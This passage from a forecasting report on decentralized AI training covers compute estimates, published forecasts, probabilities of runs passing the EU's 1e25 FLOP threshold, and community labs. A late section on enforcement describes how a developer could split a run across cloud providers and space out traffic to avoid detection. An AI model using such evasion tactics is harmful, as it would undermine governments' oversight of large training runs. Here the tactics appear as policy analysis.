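Rahman also includes a loss that the supply calculation leaves out. Small sites don't have enough memory for a model of the ideal size, so the developer has to train a smaller model on far more text. He estimates that the 1e26 FLOP run produces a model no better than one a data centre could train with 2.1e25 FLOP.

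The 1e25 FLOP case is the most useful for the forecast. It needs fewer than twice as many H100-equivalents as Covenant-72B had, though it uses 8-bit training and runs for two years. Finishing in 100 days would take about seven times as many chips as the two-year run, and more if the extra peers made training less efficient. One well-funded company could still pay for that.

### Published forecasts and who makes them

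Epoch AI concludes that decentralized training at frontier scale is technically feasible but that developers are unlikely to gather enough compute this decade. Both calculations support this. Epoch AI also expects decentralized runs not to trail very far behind, because hardware and training methods keep improving. I find this less convincing. These improvements make a fixed target easier to reach, but the leading developers benefit from them too, so they don't shrink the gap.

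Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with the main conclusion. In *Import AI 439*, Clark (2026) asks whether a decentralized run could ever rival a frontier run and answers "Probably not". He still thinks the technology is worth following, because universities, governments and independent groups could use it to pool their compute. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) calls Covenant-72B impressive but far from the frontier, since it used around 160 chips while leading developers use tens or hundreds of thousands. He suggests that decentralized projects might supply many of the models that run on people's own devices, while the largest models stay in the cloud.

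In *Import AI 409*, Clark counts INTELLECT-2 as fulfilling his forecast of a 30-billion-parameter decentralized run by April 2025, and predicts one of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025. Counting INTELLECT-2 is generous, because it fine-tuned an existing model. Covenant-72B was under way by the December deadline but finished a few months later. His timing was good, but he forecast parameter counts, which are a poor guide to compute.

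Ege Erdil told Transformer that training a frontier model on ordinary networked computers is almost impossible, but that several small data centres might manage it. The supply estimates support his view of home computers. Small data centres have enough chips in total, but someone would have to persuade or pay many of their owners to join the same run.

Companies that build decentralized networks argue that payment can gather far more hardware than volunteering. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, compared Bitcoin's average power demand of 17 gigawatts in 2022 with the 240 megawatts needed for the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. Bitcoin's network used about 70 times as much power. Long concluded that decentralized training might produce the best models because it could gather more compute than any company.

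He also argued that a higher training cost would not matter much. If the best model wins most of the market, its owners can spread the cost over a very large number of users.

The electricity comparison is out of date. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which reduced Bitcoin's lead to a factor of about nine. If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, that lead will almost disappear. Bitcoin's machines also can't train models.

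Gensyn's *GPT@home* makes a similar case and adds the example of Ethereum, which at its peak used about 70 terawatt-hours a year on several million GPUs. That is an average of 8 gigawatts, less than OpenAI might have by the end of 2027. Gensyn nevertheless expects paid networks to keep exceeding AI data centres "multiple times over". The same essay cites a projection that frontier runs will use 2e29 FLOP by 2030, nearly 70 times as much as a Bitcoin-sized run could provide.

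The most confident forecast comes from Jake Brukhman, who runs the crypto investment firm CoinFund. In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article in Fair Observer, he writes, "The question is no longer whether the gap will close, but when." He relies on Epoch AI's finding that decentralized training is growing about four times as fast as the frontier, but leaves out Epoch AI's conclusion that decentralized runs won't catch up this decade. His forecast holds only if that growth continues, and recent growth has been far slower. He also describes Pluralis-8B as a run on thousands of GPUs, although only 330 contributor machines took part in total.

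Brukhman would profit if decentralized training succeeded. CoinDesk's conference biography, *Jake Brukhman*, lists his early investments in Prime Intellect, Pluralis and Gensyn. Brukhman, Braathen and Sharma write in *Our Investment in Pluralis* that CoinFund first funded Pluralis in 2024 and co-led its next round with Union Square Ventures. Long's essay also includes thanks to "@jbrukh" for comments on a draft. Pluralis, Gensyn and Brukhman share financial interests, so the agreement among their optimistic forecasts adds little evidence.

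No public forecasting question seems to cover the size of decentralized runs, so there is no direct check on this forecast. Two questions about training runs of any kind could help establish the target. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is about whether any model will use at least 1e27 FLOP before June 2027, and Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) is about the largest run by anyone.

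### Probabilities for 2030 and 2035

The probabilities below are our judgements, informed by the calculations. We did not calculate them directly because the most important input, the share of chips that owners would offer, is a guess. The growth columns show how fast the decentralized record must grow each year from October 2026.

| A decentralized run finishes with | Growth needed by end of 2030 | Probability by end of 2030 | Growth needed by end of 2035 | Probability by end of 2035 |
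|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least as much compute as the largest run to date | 24x to 39x | under 1% | 8x to 13x | 3% |
| at least 5e26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 5.2x | 7% | 2.1x | 30% |
| more than 1e25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 2.1x | 60% | 1.4x | 75% |

#### Matching the largest run

The 3% probability for 2035 mostly reflects the chance that frontier growth slows sharply. The table shows decentralized runs needing to grow 8x to 13x a year, which assumes that the frontier keeps growing 3x to 5x a year. But even at 3x, the frontier would pass Epoch AI's estimate of the latency wall, 2e31 FLOP, in 2034. If the frontier grew only 2x a year, decentralized runs would need to grow about 5x a year.

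A complete halt at the frontier would help decentralized runs even more. They could then match a fixed record of 3e27 FLOP by the end of 2035 by growing 2.6x a year. They would still need the hardware, and a government that stopped the leading developers might also stop large decentralized runs.

#### Matching Grok 4

Cost is the main obstacle to a training run the size of Grok 4. Renting the chips would cost around $1 billion today at 40% utilization. If performance per dollar improves 1.35x a year and rental prices fall to match, the cost drops to about $250 million by the end of 2030 and $60 million by the end of 2035.

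By 2035 a rich foundation, a group of governments or a successful token network could afford that. But anyone with the money could also rent one large cluster and avoid the losses from pooling, so the probability is only 30%. The model would also be far less unusual than Grok 4 was, since Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects more than 200 models above 1e26 FLOP by 2030.

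#### Passing the EU threshold

A decentralized training run will probably exceed 1e25 FLOP, because the record has to rise only about 21-fold and recent growth of 3x to 5x a year would be more than enough. But it is unclear whether anyone will pay for such a run, now that Prime Intellect has trained its latest large model centrally and Covenant AI has left Bittensor. The probability is 60% rather than higher because there is a real chance that interest fades.

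#### What should change these numbers

The record at the end of 2027 will be the clearest early evidence. Growing from October 2026, it would reach about 2e24 FLOP at 3x a year, 3.5e24 at 5x, 8e24 at 10x and 2e25 at 20x. A completed run above 1e25 FLOP by then would settle the EU-threshold question and should raise the chance of matching Grok 4 by 2030 from 7% to perhaps 20%. If Covenant-72B still held the record, the chance of passing 1e25 FLOP by 2030 should fall to about 40%.

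Only finished runs with published token counts should change the estimates this much. Projects can announce plans for reasons unrelated to their ability to carry them out. For example, according to BlockEden.xyz, the trillion-parameter run planned on Bittensor's Subnet 3 was timed to coincide with US regulators' review of a fund that would hold TAO.

Evidence about supply could come before any record is set. If unrelated owners committed 10,000 H100-equivalents to one run for 100 days, the share offered would be more than three times the middle estimate. If H100 rental prices fell to well below $1 an hour, that would suggest that owners have chips they can't rent out. Either event should raise the two fixed-target probabilities, and a further rise in rental prices should lower them.

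A test with 100 or more copies of a model with at least 10 billion parameters would replace the weakest loss estimate. At 100 copies, Epoch AI's curve gives a penalty of about 2.5, and Rahman's simulator gives a total loss of nearly 4 for 101 sites. A measured penalty below 1.5 would make large networks of small owners more attractive, but it would hardly change the chance of matching the largest run by 2030, because even a network with no penalty would need far more chips than anyone has yet offered.

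## Whether community labs could match leading developers

Covenant-72B was almost six years behind the leading developers in compute but less far behind in capability, because a new model can match an old one with less compute. It performs roughly as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which was already behind the frontier when Meta released it in July 2023, so its capability lag was still more than two and a half years.

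A community lab could produce a very useful model without matching leading developers' compute, but matching their current capability is much harder. A lab that mainly wants a good open model also has easier options than pooling strangers' machines.

### The gap in capability

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch estimated that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98, similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model from the same period trained with similar compute. This suggests that INTELLECT-1's estimated score is low because it was trained with little compute, not because its machines were far apart.

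OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI changed its method in 2026, as Barry explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026). But the change is unlikely to account for much of the 68-point gap, which is large compared with GPT-6 Astra's four-point lead over OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top places, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

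A small lab has a better chance in a single field. Marin, an open lab that began at Stanford University in 2024 and now belongs to the non-profit Open Athena, has built a 1-billion-parameter genomic model. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes it as competitive with the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2, despite using about 1,980 times less training compute. This shows that specialisation can save compute, but it doesn't show that Marin can compete with OpenAI, because Evo 2 is a research model rather than a leading developer's flagship.

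### What better algorithms and cheaper chips can do

At the rates of progress that Epoch AI assumes, a lab that spends the same amount every year gets about four times as much from it each year. Better algorithms account for a factor of three, which also gives a rough estimate of how much compute it takes to match an older model:

compute needed ≈ the older model's training compute / 3^(years since its release)

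By the end of 2030, matching Grok 4 would take about 1.2e24 FLOP, or two and a half times what Covenant-72B used. This estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they improved only 2x a year, it would take 1.1e25 FLOP.

Leading developers benefit from the same improvements and also add chips. If their training compute grows 4x to 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x, the effective compute of their largest runs grows 12x to 15x a year, compared with 4x for a lab on a fixed budget. The lab would have to increase its spending 3x to nearly 4x every year just to keep the gap from growing.

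Community labs may also benefit less from new methods. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to quickly adopt any useful advance in decentralized training. Community labs can use only methods that others publish or that they develop themselves.

Some of the savings are already available to open labs. Marin's Snowball model has 67 billion parameters but uses only 2 billion of them for each token. Feuer reports in *Post-Training in the Open* (2026) that, before any further training, Snowball beat the lab's older 32-billion-parameter model on the older model's own set of tests, with a tenth of the compute. For another mixture-of-experts model, Marin calculated that its new recipe should be 6.7 times as fast as its old one, but the measured speedup was 3.6 times on Google's older TPU v4 chips, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026).

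Magic, an AI start-up, claims in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, for around $500,000. If other labs could do the same, the compute used for Covenant-72B could train a much stronger model. But Magic is reporting on its own method, and the claim should carry little weight until someone else reproduces it.

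Mixture-of-experts models are also hard to train on pooled hardware, because the machines have to store every parameter, including those that a given token doesn't use. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with 535 billion parameters takes about 8.6 terabytes of memory for each full copy. Each peer in a network like Covenant-72B's would need about six servers with eight B200s each, instead of one. Researchers have proposed spreading the experts across machines, but no decentralized run has tried this near that size.

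### A donated cluster

Marin trained a model of exactly that size in 2026, on compute donated by the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, the charity of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token and trained on 18 trillion tokens:

6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5e24 FLOP

That is about five times the compute of Covenant-72B. Marin had planned to finish pretraining on 1 December but finished on 5 November, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026).

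The cluster had 768 GB200 chips, or roughly 1,900 H100-equivalents, compared with about 300 in an average round of Covenant-72B. Training took around eleven weeks, which implies the chips delivered about 19% of their rated 16-bit speed. This is slightly below the 22% for Covenant-72B's servers, perhaps because mixture-of-experts models move so much data between chips. The donated cluster did so much more computation mainly because it had more chips and didn't have to discard any peers' work.

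Renting the compute for Marin's training run would have cost about $9 million at $2.60 per H100-equivalent hour. One foundation could give that much, and no one would need to persuade dozens of compute owners to cooperate.

Before training, Marin published a prediction of the finished model's score on Paloma, which tests how well a model predicts text from many sources. The lab based it on runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena called the prediction a lower bound on performance because the team planned to keep improving the model during the run. In early September, about two weeks into training, Hall wrote that the run was "lining up with our predictions". That was encouraging, but the finished model could still miss the forecast. Marin's two previous mixture-of-experts runs ended within 1% of their predicted loss, so a result close to the forecast would not be surprising.

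Marin's earlier experience also shows why a lab might prefer a dedicated cluster. It began training its 32-billion-parameter model on preemptible chips, spare capacity that the cloud provider can take back at any time. Hall recalls that one full-time employee could not manage such a large run on improvised infrastructure, especially once the training loss began to jump. The team eventually moved the run to a stable block of chips. For the 535-billion-parameter model, Marin had ten full-time staff and software that recovered from hardware failures automatically.

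The team also had about a month to test the new cluster before training began. Dial describes one fault that appeared about once every 10,000 steps, in one run out of ten, and wrecked the layer that produces the model's predictions. Such a rare fault would be harder to find on a network where every peer had different hardware and might leave the next day.

A donated cluster makes a lab dependent on a single donor, which a pool is supposed to avoid. Marin's previous large models used chips lent by Google. The Huang Foundation's gift covers the coming year, and Marin can't count on another one like it. Even with this gift, the run used about a four-thousandth of the operations in a 1e28 FLOP run, a size the leading developers could reach before the end of 2027.

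### Building on released models

A lab can skip pretraining by starting from a model that a company has released. Prime Intellect did this with INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3. For INTELLECT-3, which combined fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning, Prime Intellect switched to centralized hardware.

Prime Intellect probably trained INTELLECT-3 in one cluster for convenience, since it could send new versions of the model to the machines quickly and didn't need to check strangers' work. Epoch AI thinks INTELLECT-3's success prepares the way for larger decentralized reinforcement-learning runs, but the run may equally be evidence that a lab will choose a cluster once it can afford one.

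INTELLECT-2's quality may also have mattered. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They don't know whether decentralization caused this, because the same tests also raised doubts about other developers' reinforcement learning. Either way, the number of contributors poorly indicated how much the model had improved.

A lab that starts from a released model gets far more capability than it could afford to train on its own. In October 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 800 billion parameters. Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model so far, according to Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026). Companies also build on open models. Cursor, for example, based its coding model on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

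Further training that updates all 800 billion parameters would need about 13 terabytes of memory, or roughly 70 B200s, although methods that train only a small set of added parameters need much less. Feuer writes that very little high-quality data for reinforcement learning is public and that the open software for it is immature. Some start-ups get around this by buying private datasets and hiring large engineering teams, neither of which a community lab would get by pooling GPUs.

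### Universities and start-ups

Public and academic clusters are usually smaller. In 2026, Stanford researchers trained a model called PSI-32B on 192 H100s, completing the first large run on the university's Marlowe cluster. Stanford's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2* (2026) announced that the next cycle for such runs would begin in July. At 40% utilization, 192 H100s could do about 6.6e23 FLOP in 100 days, a little more than was used for Covenant-72B, the largest decentralized run to date. One university can therefore supply that much compute, but its researchers have to take turns using the cluster.

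Start-ups with investors can go further. Arcee AI trained its 400-billion-parameter Trinity model on 2,048 B300s for 33 days. The model cost about $20 million, half the venture capital the company had raised, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. Thinking Machines Lab trained a larger open model, Inkling. It has 41 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*. Those figures imply about 1.1e25 FLOP of training compute.

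| Model | Source of the compute | Training compute (FLOP) | How many times larger a 3e27 FLOP run is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | many owners, paid in tokens | 4.8e23 | 6,000 |
| Marin 535B | one foundation's gift | 2.5e24 | 1,200 |
| Inkling | a start-up with investors | 1.1e25 | 270 |

Inkling is just above the EU's threshold, but the company itself said it was not the strongest model available. The Decoder reports that it also trailed the best open models from China.

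Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. That estimate describes companies such as the large Chinese developers, which train models on their own or rented clusters and then release them, so it doesn't measure how far behind projects that pool compute are.

Community labs are further behind. According to Feuer, Marin estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the leading open-weight models of similar size. That lag can't simply be added to the four months, since the best closed models are probably far larger than Snowball. Snowball's lag is still much shorter than Covenant-72B's, even though Marin used only about a quarter of the compute. Better methods and further training mattered more here than the size of the run.

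Trailing the leading developers matters less to some labs than to others. Dial argues that a model meant to be users' first choice is worth little unless it is the best available, while one built to approach the frontier loses value only gradually as its quality falls. Marin aims to build the second kind, as a base for open research. A decentralized lab with the same aim could succeed without matching the leading developers, but one that hopes to pay its contributors from sales would find that harder.

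### Which thresholds a decentralized run could cross

The EU's 1e25 FLOP threshold is the most important legal threshold that a decentralized run could plausibly cross this decade. The estimated chance that one will cross it by the end of 2030 is 60%. Such a run would still be far below the frontier. If frontier compute grew 3x to 5x a year, the largest run at the end of 2028 would use 3,500 to 11,000 times as much compute as a run at the threshold.

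The model would also be one of many above the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect 103 to 306 such models by then, with a median of 165. They base this on Epoch AI's list of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones, so the real number could be higher. Some of the models would not be subject to EU law because their developers don't offer them in the EU.

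Kumar and Manning also expect 45 to 148 models by the end of 2028 to exceed 1e26 FLOP, the threshold in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework. A decentralized run is much less likely to reach that threshold, since it would need about 200 times Covenant-72B's compute.

Regulators could keep the number of covered models small by tying the threshold to the largest run at the time. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute would capture 14 to 16 new models a year. But that rule would exempt any decentralized run likely to happen before 2030, while a fixed threshold would cover such a run along with hundreds of ordinary models. The European Commission's AI Office can raise or lower the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP, so it may change before 2030.

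A fixed compute threshold also covers more capable models as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, a 1e25 FLOP run at the end of 2030 would use about eight times the compute needed to match Grok 4. Even at 2x a year, the run would roughly match Grok 4. So a decentralized model could use thousands of times less compute than the largest run and still be more capable than any model that existed when the EU wrote its rules.

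### How urgent the problem is

Many proposals for controlling AI rely on the fact that large training runs need large data centres, which governments can find and inspect. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized training limits such enforcement. If strangers' machines can train a model of a certain size, a government that watches only large data centres can't reliably control models up to that size. Decentralized training runs are currently limited to about 5e23 FLOP, far less than the training compute of any model that worries regulators, but the limit could rise to 1e25 by 2030.

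Kryś and colleagues also worry about deliberate evasion. A developer could split one run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees a large customer. A cloud company might notice regular bursts of traffic to the same addresses, but it would need information from its competitors to recognise that the traffic was part of a larger run. Low-communication methods make detection harder still, since a developer could space out the exchanges to disguise the pattern. Rahman's $31 million design for a 1e25 FLOP run on 34 small sites suggests that this kind of evasion is affordable.

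Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think such fears are overstated. They told Transformer that governments can track who buys large numbers of chips, and that cloud providers already collect data on how customers use their computing power. Sharing that data would reveal a customer who split a training run among several providers. Secret sites would also need huge amounts of new fibre, which is hard to hide.

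This argument is convincing for frontier runs, which need so many chips that their owners can't easily hide them. It is weaker for runs around 1e25 FLOP, because low-communication methods need no new fibre and 34 sites with 16 chips each would not attract much attention. Cloud companies would also have to set up the sharing scheme first. Kryś and colleagues say that work on identifying cloud customers and monitoring their workloads is progressing too slowly.

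Reinforcement learning may weaken the case for waiting. Much of it needs little communication, so Transformer expects its growth to make large facilities and new cables less necessary. Ege Erdil cautions that nobody understands this kind of training well enough to be sure. Regulators could still monitor the central training cluster and the released base model.

Stopping a decentralized training run could be harder than finding it. A government that wanted to halt a dangerous model's training today could go to the company or the data centre, but Kryś and colleagues warn that a network with no central coordinator might have no obvious person or place to approach. The same network might also run the finished model. Using an ordinary open model on a large scale still requires expensive chips, which gives authorities another point of control, but a peer-to-peer network could supply those chips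 from thousands of owners.

No existing run has gone that far. Pluralis ran essential parts of its network itself, and Covenant-72B depended on a validator. A decentralized model would also have to add to the danger from models that are already available. As long as Meta and Chinese companies release models only months behind the frontier, anyone who wants a capable model without restrictions can download one, so a decentralized model years behind adds little risk. Kryś and colleagues accept that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized AI stays well behind and defences improve. They also see possible benefits, such as a less concentrated AI industry and training on private data that never leaves its owner.

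That argument for waiting would fail if companies stopped releasing strong models, either by choice or because governments prevented it. Decentralized projects could then become the main source of new unrestricted models. Rules can take years to prepare. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, but its duties for the largest general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025.

Some preparation would be useful however large decentralized runs become. Kryś and colleagues still support export controls, because even decentralized training needs many chips, and suggest that the controls also take into account memory speed and the networking equipment inside servers. The AI Act places duties on a model's provider rather than on the data centre's owner. It would therefore cover a run like Covenant-72B or Pluralis-8B if it crossed the threshold, since both had an organiser that released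 the model under its own name.
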